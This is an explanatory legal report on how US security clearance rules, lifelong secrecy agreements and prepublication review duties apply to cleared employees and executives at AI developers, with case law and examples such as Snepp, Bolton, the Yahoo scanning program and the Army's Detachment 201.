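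On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the federal district court in Washington granted Zaid a preliminary injunction. He found that Zaid would probably succeed in showing that the government had punished him for representing its opponents and had denied him the individual review that other clearance holders receive. The injunction stopped the government from applying the memorandum to Zaid, but agencies could still revoke his clearance for independent reasons through the normal process. The government appealed to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

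The government argues that the Constitution lets the president decide who sees national secrets, and that under *Egan* judges may not second-guess his view of the national interest. It also argues that a president who has lost confidence in someone shouldn't have to keep sharing secrets with them until a hearing ends. Critics reply that *Egan* protects judgments about whether a person can be trusted, and that these orders contain no such judgment about most of the people they affect. They argue that a retaliatory order doesn't become a security decision just because it concerns a clearance.

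The critics have the stronger argument about SentinelOne's other employees, because who a person's colleague is doesn't show whether that person is reliable. The cases also suggest that an order can work as pressure even if it might not survive in court. In March 2025 Trump issued an order against the law firm Paul Weiss that included suspending its staff's clearances. He withdrew it within a week, after the firm agreed to provide $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Four other firms fought similar orders and won in the district court. But the orders also threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts, so clearances were only part of the pressure.

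An AI developer could be more vulnerable than SentinelOne. OpenAI has promised the Department of War that cleared engineers and safety researchers will take part in its classified work, and it couldn't keep that promise if the president suspended all their clearances. In its dispute with Anthropic, the department instead used supply-chain rules against the company as a whole.

At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, an industry representative complained that the government had given companies no formal guidance on carrying out executive orders since January 2025, particularly on removing the clearances of former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards. OpenAI's board includes one such official, Paul Nakasone.

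## Lifelong secrecy and review before publication

The duty of secrecy continues after a clearance ends. Some current and former clearance holders must also submit certain texts to the government before showing them to anyone else, a procedure called prepublication review. This second duty depends on which agreements a person has signed, and the most common one doesn't include it.

### SF 312 and Form 4414

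Everyone who signs SF 312, the standard nondisclosure agreement, promises never to give classified information to an unauthorized person, even if the information was only spoken or was never marked as classified. The promise covers each piece of information until the government declassifies it.

SF 312 contains no explicit or implicit requirement to submit writing for review before publication, according to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system. Signers who are worried about a text can ask for a review. However, if they are unsure whether something is classified, they must check with an authorized official before disclosing it, and they are liable if they reasonably should have known that it was. An engineer who has signed only SF 312 can therefore usually publish a blog post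 without asking, but risks liability for misjudging whether something in it is classified.

Signers are still bound by their promise after a secret leaks. If a newspaper prints the secret, a signer who confirms that the report is accurate makes another unauthorized disclosure. This could easily come up at an AI developer, because models are trained on internet text that may include leaked documents. If a chatbot repeats a classified detail about a weapon, a cleared employee who knows whether it is true can't tell uncleared colleagues, although those colleagues break no promise by speculating about it.

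People with access to SCI also sign Form 4414, which does require review. They must submit any text, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain SCI, that describes activities related to SCI, or that they have reason to believe derives from it. The text goes to the agency that last authorized their access. They can't show it to anyone without SCI access until the agency gives written permission, which it must grant or refuse within 30 working days. This duty also lasts for life. The agreement for special access programs has a similar clause.

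The two forms also treat earnings differently. SF 312 gives the government any money the signer makes by disclosing classified information. Form 4414 gives it the money from any publication that breaks the agreement, so an author who skips a required review can lose a book's royalties even if the book contains no classified information.

A national security solutions architect at Anthropic needs SCI access and so has a duty to submit work for review before publication. Neither form imposes that duty on a colleague with Top Secret eligibility who works only on collateral material, although agency rules may still do so.

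### Agency rules

Until 2024, each intelligence agency set its own rules on review. In July 2024, the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 711 (ICD 711), which Just Security's *The ODNI’s New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process* describes as the first guidance for all the agencies. The directive applies to anyone an intelligence agency sponsored for access to classified intelligence, including employees of private companies. They must submit for review any personal writing that a "fully-informed person" with access might reasonably think contains classified intelligence or derives from it.

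Some people took this to mean that they had to submit everything, since nobody can know what a fully informed person would think. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews*, a 2025 memo, answers that authors don't have to submit a text if they have a factual basis for believing that a reasonable, informed intelligence professional wouldn't consider it classified. A text that only repeats an official disclosure may meet this test. Authors who think their text is unclassified, but can see how such a professional might reasonably disagree, must submit it.

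The CIA's rule is broader. According to the agency's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, officers and contractors who signed its standard secrecy agreement must submit anything related to intelligence for review. This includes material on any subject on which they had access to classified information, even if they never worked on it. The rule covers scholarly papers, blogs, speeches and tattoos, but exempts writing on subjects such as gardening and stamp collecting.

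At the NSA, the duty covers "affiliates", which include contractors and subcontractors. They must submit for review any official information that they obtained through their association with the agency and want to make public (NSA, 2021). The examples in NSA's *Prepublication Review* include research papers, internet postings and résumés.

The Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024) requires current and former personnel to submit a text for review if it contains official department information and relates to national security, or if a nondisclosure agreement requires it. "Personnel" includes anyone hired "by or for" part of the department through a contractual arrangement. This clearly covers a contractor who works at the Pentagon, but it is less clear whether it covers an engineer whom OpenAI hired for its own business and later assigned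 to a classified contract.

| Source of the duty | Who must submit | Where the text goes | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF 312 | Nobody, though anyone can ask for a review | Current or last agency | None set |
| Form 4414 | Anyone who has had SCI access | Agency that last authorized the access | 30 working days |
| ICD 711 | Anyone whose access an intelligence agency sponsored | Current or last intelligence agency; for company staff, the sponsoring agency | Target of 30 business days, or 90 days for books |
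| CIA | Signers of its secrecy agreement | The CIA's review board | Days to months |
| NSA | Current and former affiliates | The NSA's prepublication office | 25 working days in the policy, 30 on the website |
| Defense Department | Current and former personnel, including some contractors | The part of the department where they work or last worked; former personnel can also use the Pentagon's central review office | Authors must submit technical papers 20 business days ahead, and books 120 |

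Paul Nakasone of OpenAI's board has secrecy and prepublication review duties from his time at the NSA, and Anthropic's adviser David Cohen has them from the CIA, whether or not either man is cleared today. Under the Department of Justice's *Prepublication Review*, the FBI's records division receives texts by people who signed agreements with a review clause.

Agencies had to rewrite their nondisclosure agreements to match ICD 711, and people who signed an older agreement can ask to replace it with the new one. This could be worthwhile for a former intelligence officer who publishes research at an AI developer and whose older agreement is broader.

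The Pentagon's 2024 rule may no longer be in force. The department wrote it as a temporary measure that would expire after a year, then extended it in September 2025. The Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, a list of such rules, gave November 8, 2026, as the new expiration date. It is unclear whether the department has extended the rule again. The permanent instructions it was meant to replace were still on the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list in September. If the temporary rule has lapsed, authors are again subject to the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5230.09* (2019), which requires review of official information on any subject "of significant concern" to the department, surely including AI.

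### How a review works

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer who had SCI access through a contract with an intelligence agency writes an essay about how analysts use language models. She asks the lab's security office or DCSA which agency sponsored her access, then sends that agency the essay. Under ICD 711, she must send it before she shows it to an editor, a co-author or her own lawyer, unless that person is authorized to see classified intelligence.

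The agency acknowledges the essay and checks whether it touches on other agencies' secrets. If it does, the agency should refer it to them within 10 business days, and they should answer within 15. If the whole review takes more than 30 business days, the agency must tell her why and update her every four weeks. These deadlines are only targets, since ODNI specified that the directive gives authors no enforceable rights. Silence doesn't count as approval, and at the NSA and the Pentagon an author must keep waiting for written permission after the deadline passes.

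ODNI requires reviewers to be impartial and free of political bias. They may show the essay only to people needed for the review. The agency then sends a consolidated reply that marks which passages she can publish, must change or must leave out. Where feasible, the reviewers should help her find unclassified wording. They may also ask her to remove sensitive but unclassified information.

The Department of Defense distinguishes between binding amendments and optional recommendations. It promises not to take action against an author who acted in good faith if someone later finds a secret in the approved text, but an author who ignores a recommendation loses that protection.

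Approval covers only the text the reviewers saw. The NSA lets authors correct grammar or delete passages afterward, but new information or context requires another review. This rule suits memoirs better than research papers, whose authors may add experiments after each round of comments.

If the researcher disagrees with the decision, she has 60 business days to appeal under ICD 711, and the agency aims to decide within another 30. She should attach official documents showing that the information isn't secret, because at the Pentagon a list of news articles won't be enough. If she appeals immediately and everyone meets their targets, the review and appeal together take about three months. She can then go to court. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges should make sure the CIA has good reasons for classifying a passage, while deferring to its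 expertise on the likely harm.

### What happens to authors who skip review

Failing to submit a text isn't a crime in itself, but the government can sue the author for breaking the agreement, ask a judge to block publication, and take the author's earnings from the text. It can also revoke the author's clearance. ISOO notes that the government can't fire a private company's employee, but can keep that employee off classified projects and may act against the company under its contract. If the text discloses secrets, prosecutors can bring charges under laws such as the Espionage Act, and most such disclosures carry a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

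Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents while working for a private contractor, published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for review. A federal court in Virginia ruled that the book and several of his speeches broke his agreements with the CIA and NSA. In 2020 the court awarded the government more than $5 million of his earnings.

Blocking a book is harder. John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, had signed SF 312 and SCI agreements. In April 2020 the official reviewing his memoir concluded that it no longer contained classified information, but the White House began another review and withheld written approval. Bolton went ahead, and the government sued. Judge Royce Lamberth refused to stop the book because copies had already spread around the world, although he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreements. The Justice Department dropped the lawsuit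 in 2021. A blog post spreads faster than a book, so an injunction would do little unless the government learned of the post in advance.

### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

Courts usually treat government orders against publication as the most serious restriction on speech, but they have made an exception for people who promised secrecy in return for access.

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, planned to write a nonfiction account of the agency, and the CIA sued to make him submit it for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit enforced his secrecy agreement, but only for classified information that the government hadn't officially disclosed. The First Amendment protected the rest. The court also thought that the CIA should respond within 30 days, because a long delay would make the restriction unreasonable. Marchetti's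 book appeared in 1974 with blank spaces where the CIA had insisted on deletions.

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it for review. Although the government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had to hand over all his profits, about $140,000. The majority reasoned that he had held a position of trust, and that an author can't be relied on to know which details would harm the agency. It also suggested in a footnote that the CIA could impose reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a signed agreement. The court decided the case without full briefing or oral argument, which Justice John Paul Stevens criticized in his dissent.

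Five former officials challenged the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Pentagon and ODNI in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules were too vague, covered too much and had no binding deadlines. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit rejected the challenge, holding that *Snepp* controlled the case and that the systems were reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in May 2022.

The best argument for review is that it works better than any alternative. Nobody can take back a secret after publication, and a former employee may not know that a seemingly harmless detail fills a gap in what a foreign intelligence service knows. Authors agreed to review in exchange for access they could have refused, and an honest author with no secrets to tell loses only some time.

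The best argument against lifelong review is that the Supreme Court decided too much in *Snepp* with too little thought. The case concerned one CIA officer who ignored a clear promise, and the government now relies on it for rules that apply to millions of people. Reviewers can delay a critic's book until interest in it has faded, or approve a friendly one quickly, and the author would struggle to prove why. Some people stay out of government because of the requirement. In a second article in Just Security, one of the writers reports turning down a national security job partly for this reason. AI researchers who expect to publish for decades have the same reason to decline classified work.

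The case for some kind of review is strong, but the lack of binding deadlines is hard to defend. The court in *Marchetti* treated 30 days as the most that a reasonable system would need, while the Pentagon's rule allows reviews of more than 240 business days if senior officials explain the delay. The rule also lets the department demand cuts to unclassified information that poses an "identifiable and describable" risk to national security, which seems to go beyond *Marchetti*. The plaintiffs in *Edgar* challenged the review systems as a whole, so an author who faces an unreasonable delay or deletion could still sue over that decision.

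### Volumes and delays

The plaintiffs in *Edgar* cited CIA records showing that submissions to the agency's review board rose from 43 in 1977 to about 8,400 in 2015. More recent numbers are hard to find. ICD 711 requires intelligence agencies to track every submission and report the figures to ODNI each year, but it doesn't require ODNI to publish them.

Evidence about delays is also patchy. The CIA warns that even routine requests such as résumés can take weeks or months. DOPSR, the Pentagon's central review office, tells authors that books are taking several months because submissions have increased. CRYPTOLOG's *Pre-Publication Review*, a notice from a naval cryptologists' association, says NSA reviews take 30 to 90 days or more, an unofficial estimate by people who often submit articles. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator and one of the *Edgar* plaintiffs, waited nearly eight months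 for the review of a book about the abuse of prisoners.

A few months' wait for the agency's reply is usually acceptable for a historian but often too long for an AI researcher, because a paper that compares the best current models may be out of date by then.

### A former NSA mathematician's paper

A mathematician who left the NSA three years ago and now works at an AI developer does not need to submit a paper on making training runs cheaper for review if it has nothing to do with their work at the agency. If the paper applies a method learned there, the mathematician must submit it for review, even if the method looks like ordinary mathematics.

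It is unclear whether new work in the same field requires review. Suppose the mathematician studied a type of encryption at the NSA and now uses a model to find a weakness in it, starting from published papers. The NSA exempts information that isn't about the intelligence agencies, wasn't obtained through the author's association with the NSA, and isn't related to the author's work there. A paper on the weakness would pass the first two tests but arguably fail the third, and the policy doesn't make clear whether an author must pass all three.

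The mathematician has good arguments for not submitting. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or had someone produce for it, and an independent discovery at a private lab is none of these. But an informed reader might reasonably suspect that the idea came from the NSA, in which case ODNI's memo requires submission. The prudent choice is to submit. (The NSA has also wanted a first look at cryptographic findings by people who never worked for it, which a later section discusses.)

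The NSA accepts only full and final texts from people writing in a private capacity, but ICD 711 forbids showing uncleared co-authors a text that needs review before the review. Read literally, these rules make it almost impossible to write such a paper with colleagues in a shared document. The mathematician could write the sensitive part alone and submit it as a finished text, but the NSA would still have to review the complete paper. The NSA also checks whether the text describes an invention the agency might want to patent.

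The NSA requires authors to submit biographies and résumés that describe their work there for review, even if the accompanying paper needs none. A line on a conference website about "ten years of cryptanalysis at the NSA" should therefore go through the agency first. Former affiliates who are asked to comment on an unpublished text about the agency, as in peer review, must notify the NSA of the request and treat their comments as a publication of their own.

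### An engineer's blog post on leaving

Cleared employees don't have to submit everything they write for government review. For example, a cleared engineer who resigns from an AI developer can explain why in a blog post without review if the post is about the company's leadership, its culture or its unclassified safety research.

If the engineer had SCI access, Form 4414 requires review of any description of the SCI project, even one that leaves out every classified detail. The form covers descriptions of activities that relate to SCI as well as the secrets themselves, so the engineer would have to submit a sentence such as "our model misread intercepted messages".

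It is unclear whether an engineer with only collateral access needs review before publishing. SF 312 doesn't require it, but the Pentagon's 2024 rule covers blog posts and may apply to the engineer as someone hired for the department through a contract. If it does, a post about how the military used the model would need review. Authors must submit blog posts at least 15 business days before publication, so an engineer who wants to post on the last day of work would need to submit the text about three weeks earlier, perhaps before giving the lab notice. Submitting any post that discusses the classified contract is sensible, since a mistake could end the engineer's chances of another cleared job.

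### A contribution to a system card

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, risks and test results. Most of a card needs no government review. For example, a section on how often the model makes up facts doesn't need review just because a cleared employee wrote it.

The agency that controls the information must review and clear any section based on classified testing before it is published. For example, if a cleared employee judges whether the model gives correct answers about nuclear weapon design, the Department of Energy probably has to clear the text. Publishing the score, or even an example of a wrong answer, could show a reader which answers are right.

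Much of this duty falls on the company. The NISPOM rule forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about a classified contract without the review the contract specifies, apart from basic facts such as the contract's existence. The Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021) describes a mandatory review of "defense industry work products" before release. Those products would include a section of a system card about tests for the department.

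It is less clear whether the employee must also submit the section personally. ICD 711 covers texts that people write in a "personal capacity", which ODNI defines as anything that isn't written officially for the US government or on its behalf. This seems to include work for a private employer, such as a lab's system card. If the section might derive from classified intelligence, the employee should therefore make sure that the right agency has approved it before uncleared colleagues read it. The lab has to leave time for this before the model's release, and for another review if someone adds a result later.

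### Testimony to Congress

A cleared researcher who testifies about AI's effect on jobs, using public research, doesn't need review. The Department of Defense's review rule includes congressional testimony given in a private capacity, so written testimony about the military's use of a model needs review if the rule applies to the researcher and the testimony contains official information about national security. Form 4414 requires review of testimony that describes SCI work, unless everyone who will receive it is authorized to have SCI.

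The Pentagon requires speakers to submit speeches and remarks for review at least five business days ahead, which may be difficult when a committee invites a witness on short notice. Witnesses can answer unexpected questions without review but can't disclose anything classified. The safest response to a question about classified information is to offer to continue in a closed session with people authorized to hear it.

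Congress can sometimes demand secrets directly. For example, the law that punishes disclosing communications intelligence doesn't prohibit giving it to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it. Whistleblowers' lawful disclosures to Congress and inspectors general follow separate rules, which the next section covers.

### The lab's own approval

AI developers also control what their staff publish, mainly to protect trade secrets, avoid helping people misuse their models and keep announcements on schedule. Google DeepMind tightened its review process in 2025 and, according to the *Financial Times*, began holding back some strategic papers on generative AI for six months. An employee who needs both approvals must get them separately, because the government doesn't review papers for trade secrets and the lab can't decide whether they reveal classified information.

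Most of a lab's lawyers, managers and communications staff are uncleared, so they can't read a text that requires agency review until the agency has approved it. If they then ask for more than cuts and rewording, the author may have to send it back to the agency. A lab can reduce the delay by including a few cleared people in its approval process, who can read a sensitive draft before the agency does if they are authorized to see the information in it.

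A lab can't submit an employee's personal work to the Pentagon's central review office, which accepts such works only from the author and not from lawyers or other intermediaries, even cleared ones. The author of an unpublished research paper may therefore have to send the government a text that the lab considers confidential. ICD 711 limits who can read a submission and why, but an employment contract may still forbid the employee to share the paper without the lab's permission.

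## When duties to the government conflict with duties to the employer

An employee can usually satisfy both the lab and the government. For example, the lab wants its cleared staff to file travel reports because missed reports can endanger its contracts. But sometimes an employee must tell the government something the lab wants to keep confidential, or withhold information from the lab. A few executives also hold government posts.

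### What an employee owes the lab

American law treats an employee as an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow, employees must act loyally for their employer's benefit in everything connected with the job. An engineer can't divert the lab's customers to her own startup, or use the lab's confidential information for her own purposes or anyone else's. California courts disagree about how far ordinary employees owe the full duties of a trustee, but they expect loyalty while the job lasts.

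The duty of loyalty has limits. The Restatement requires employees to follow instructions only if they are lawful, and California's Labor Code also excuses employees from following unlawful ones. An earlier edition of the Restatement adds that an agent may reveal confidential information to protect a superior interest, such as when the employer is committing a crime.

Most labs also have employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which is more specific and continues after the job ends. It typically covers unreleased models, training methods and business plans, including information that wouldn't count as a trade secret.

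Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights and training methods can qualify. The owner can sue over a theft, and the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter sets a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 years for stealing one for anyone else's economic benefit.

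### Reports the law requires

Suppose a cleared researcher's agreement forbids her to mention an unannounced partnership to anyone outside the lab, and she plans to meet the partner's French staff while on holiday in Paris. SEAD 3 requires her travel report to include planned contacts with foreign companies and the reason for each, so she can't fully comply with both the directive and the agreement.

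She should file the report. Courts refuse to enforce a promise when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and regulations count as evidence of public policy. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company promised to keep its results confidential, then told a neighboring landowner that its client's oil well ran under his land. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because enforcing it would have helped conceal wrongdoing. No law had required the surveyor to speak, so an employee who is legally required to report should have an even stronger defense.

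The NISPOM rule binds both the lab and its cleared employees, and the lab agrees to follow it when it signs the security agreement with DCSA. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the lab to have a graduated scale of discipline for employees who violate the rule. A lab that punished the researcher for her report would be punishing her for following a rule it is supposed to enforce.

The argument is slightly weaker for someone who holds a clearance only as an Army reservist, because only SEAD 3 applies, which is an executive branch directive, not a regulation. A court would probably still refuse to let a private contract block the report, although no published decision appears to settle the question.

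The researcher's duty to the government covers only what the report requires. The appendix to SEAD 3, formally the Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), requires no technical details of an employer's work. The closest requirements are the reason for a foreign contact and the type of information a suspicious stranger wanted. She can write "to discuss joint research" without attaching the research plan, or report that a stranger asked about training methods without explaining the methods.

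If an official from an agency that doesn't sponsor a cleared employee's clearance asks her over coffee about the lab's next model, SEAD 3 doesn't require her to answer, and she still owes the lab confidentiality.

### Confidentiality agreements at government contractors

Government contractors must also follow FAR 52.203-19, the Federal Acquisition Regulation clause titled *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017). They can't require employees or subcontractors to sign or comply with an agreement that restricts lawful reporting of waste, fraud or abuse related to a government contract. Contractors must tell current staff that any such restriction in an older agreement no longer applies, and include the same terms in their subcontracts.

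The clause protects only reports to an investigator or law enforcement official authorized to receive them, such as an agency's inspector general. It clearly covers a report that the lab billed the Pentagon for work it never did, but it normally doesn't cover a travel report or a report that a colleague drinks too much. The clause doesn't affect SF 312, Form 4414 or other government secrecy agreements, so it doesn't let anyone disclose classified information to an unauthorized person.

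A contractor can break this rule without meaning to. Inside Government Contracts (2017) warned that standard confidentiality wording could disqualify a company from contracts or expose it to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2016), submitting an offer counts as representing that the bidder doesn't use forbidden agreements. The ban depends on annual spending laws, and the government would change the regulation if Congress dropped the ban.

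The rule survived last year's rewrite of federal procurement regulations. *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*, from the law firm Schwabe, describes the changes to the relevant part as mostly minor. Under the same part, the government can suspend or debar a contractor that knowingly fails to promptly disclose credible evidence of certain federal crimes connected with a contract. A lab with such evidence would therefore have to disclose information that it might have wanted its employee to keep quiet about.

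In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The complaint concerned securities law and didn't mention clearances, but a term like that would also conflict with cleared employees' duty to make security reports.

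Some AI agreements may not contain the clause. The Pentagon described its $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025 as an "other transaction agreement", a kind of deal to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally doesn't apply. The employee could still rely on the principle that a contract can't block a legally required report.

### Trade secrets in a security report

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They can disclose it to an official "directly or indirectly", which should cover a report that goes through the FSO. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing made under seal.

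Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee but can't recover extra damages or attorney fees.

The immunity covers some security reports better than others.

| What the report is about | Does the immunity cover a trade secret in it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague copies model weights for a foreign government | Yes, because the employee suspects economic espionage |
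| A stranger asks how the lab trains its models | Probably, if the employee suspects an attempt to steal secrets |
| A colleague drinks heavily and may mishandle secrets | Probably not, unless the employee also suspects a violation |
| The employee will meet an unannounced foreign research partner | No, because the meeting is lawful |

The word "solely" could also leave some reports unprotected. A cleared employee usually files a report because SEAD 3 requires it, and may suspect a crime as well. A court might decide that such a report has two purposes, though it would be odd to deny someone protection because reporting the crime was also mandatory.

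Employees have other defenses when the immunity doesn't apply. The ordinary crime of trade secret theft requires intent to convert the secret for someone's economic benefit, and knowledge or intent that this will injure its owner. A routine security report meets neither requirement. In a civil case, the employee could argue that the lab consented to required reports when it agreed to follow the NISPOM rule. But these defenses cover only the information the report requires, so someone who adds an unrelated model architecture to a travel report would face serious legal risk.

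The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a colleague's files to gather evidence. It mentions liability under trade secret law but not under contracts, so a lab could try suing for breach of the confidentiality agreement instead. Employees may have to prove why they took the information. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee gave company documents to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because it didn't yet know enough about the documents and his plans for them.

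### Secrets kept from the boss

Under Executive Order 13526, a person has a "need to know" classified information only if they need it for a lawful and authorized government function. Wanting to improve a commercial product doesn't qualify. Even a chief executive with a clearance therefore has no automatic right to see a classified project at their own company, and one without a clearance has no right to see any.

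An employee who refuses to give classified information to an executive who isn't authorized to receive it isn't being disloyal. The Restatement of Agency requires employees to give their employer important facts only if they can do so without violating a superior duty to someone else. SF 312 creates such a duty to the government, and a manager's order to break it would be unlawful.

The NISPOM rule lets a company's board formally exclude directors and executives from classified matters, by name, if they don't need clearances for their roles. The board records that they won't have access to classified information and don't hold positions that would let them harm the company's performance of classified contracts. When the company reports changes in its key managers to DCSA, it must state whether it has excluded any of them. An uncleared foreign investor could sit on a lab's board under this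 arrangement, if the government accepted the investor's influence over the company.

Excluded directors can still approve a budget for classified work or decide that the company should stop doing it, but they have to decide without knowing some of the facts. Suppose a cleared safety researcher at OpenAI sees the model make dangerous mistakes on a classified network, and the team that could retrain it is mostly uncleared. She can ask the customer to clear a few team members to work on the problem, or to approve an unclassified description of it. She can also tell a cleared colleague who needs the information for the contract, but she can't simply send the failed conversations to the training team.

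She can also challenge the classification. The executive order prohibits classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and agencies are supposed to answer a formal challenge within 60 days. The information remains classified while she waits, and in that time an AI lab might train a new version of the model, perhaps with the same fault.

Withholding information can also be difficult at a company with public shareholders. Joseph Nacchio held a security clearance as chief executive of the telephone company Qwest. Prosecutors accused him of selling shares in 2001 because he knew the company would probably miss its financial targets. He wanted to use classified evidence to show that he had expected valuable secret contracts, though the case doesn't establish that they would have materialized. The trial judge excluded much of the evidence, a jury convicted him in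 2007, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. The case suggests that a cleared executive shouldn't count on using classified information to explain a share sale.

### Surveillance orders, AT&T and Yahoo

Internet companies have had employees who keep secrets of this kind for decades. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government require companies to help with surveillance, often with a secret court's approval. In June 2013 The New York Times reported that employees who handled FISA orders couldn't discuss the details even with others at their company, and that some had clearances. It cited a former senior official and a lawyer for a technology company.

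But the secrecy doesn't always depend on a clearance. An FBI national security letter, for example, can require an uncleared person to hand over certain customer records and keep the request secret. The recipient can tell a lawyer and the people needed to comply, who must also keep it secret. These cases show that a company can function with employees who hide part of their job from colleagues, but they don't show how many of those employees had clearances or whether any hid an order from the company's lawyers.

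The best-known account of a secret room inside a company comes from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician in San Francisco who gave evidence in 2006 in a lawsuit over government surveillance. He said an NSA representative had come to the building in 2002 to interview another technician for a special job. The company then built a locked room, and equipment outside it copied internet traffic and sent the copy inside. By Klein's account, regular technicians couldn't enter, and the technician who worked there had NSA clearance.

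Klein's account is good evidence that a clearance can separate people who work on the same network, but weaker evidence of a conflict between the cleared technician and AT&T, because local managers knew about the room and the company had built it. Klein couldn't directly observe what the NSA did with the traffic.

He also had no clearance for the work, so his dispute was mainly with his former employer. AT&T claimed the documents he had taken were confidential and asked for them back. The judge kept them under seal but let the plaintiffs use them. The lawsuit against AT&T failed after Congress gave telephone companies immunity in 2008.

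Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had built software the previous year to search all incoming email for information that US intelligence wanted. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the general counsel had decided to comply and had engineers from the email team write the program without telling the security team. The security staff found it within weeks and at first thought that hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned after learning that Mayer had authorized the program, according to the report.

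Yahoo called the article misleading and said the scanning it described didn't exist on its systems. The New York Times reported that the company had adapted a filter for spam and child sexual abuse images to comply with a secret court order. None of these accounts establishes that Mayer or the engineers were acting under security clearances. But they do suggest that if only a few people at an AI developer know a government tool is on its servers, the security team may treat the tool as an attack or leave a real flaw in it unfixed.

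### Executives in the Army Reserve

Some technology executives are also military officers, so they owe the government more than a contractor does. On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four of them as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a Reserve unit of part-time advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Three more joined on June 10, 2026. The table is based on the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) and more recent news about several members' jobs.

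| Officer | Post when commissioned | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | The same, as of June 2026 |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | The same, as of December 2026 |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Founder of Warp Sciences, a drug chemistry startup |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly at OpenAI | Co-founder of Arda, a manufacturing AI startup; still an adviser to Thinking Machines in June 2026 |
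| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | The same, as of June 2026 |
| Sam Pullara | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | The same, as of June 2026 |
| Serkan Piantino | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research; formerly at Reddit | No current employer in the Army's announcement |

Bosworth was still Meta's technology chief on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation*. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* reported McGrew's role at Arda. Weil was both an Army officer and an OpenAI executive for about ten months, until he left OpenAI in April 2026.

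The Army announced the unit before it had worked out the officers' roles, and an Army official told Defense One (2025) that there was no answer yet on which projects they would work on. They joined as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists who fill individual posts instead of training with a Reserve unit. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, 2025) reported that the officers wouldn't withdraw from business dealings with the Defense Department. An Army spokesman answered that the officers weren't making purchasing decisions.

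The Army now describes stricter rules. Its spokesman told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) that the officers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task. They can't take part in choosing vendors. The Army's chief technology officer said Sankar couldn't work on AI programs as a reservist but had helped with talent management.

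These rules cover the executives' work as officers but don't clearly stop Bosworth from negotiating for Meta with another part of the Pentagon. Federal law makes it a crime for officers to take part in a government matter that affects their own finances. Its limits on representing a company before the government are looser for people who serve only occasionally. For them, the limits generally apply to matters they worked on as officers, and cover more matters after they serve more than 60 days in a year. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* gives the unit's annual minimum as 112 hours, or 14 eight-hour days.

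The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments violate conflict-of-interest laws, The Next Web reported. Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options. The Army defends the program by saying it needs expertise it doesn't have. Its chief technology officer also argued that units respond differently to someone in uniform, and that the executives can be deployed. Reviewing every task is a reasonable safeguard, but outsiders can't judge how well it works because the Army has published few details about them.

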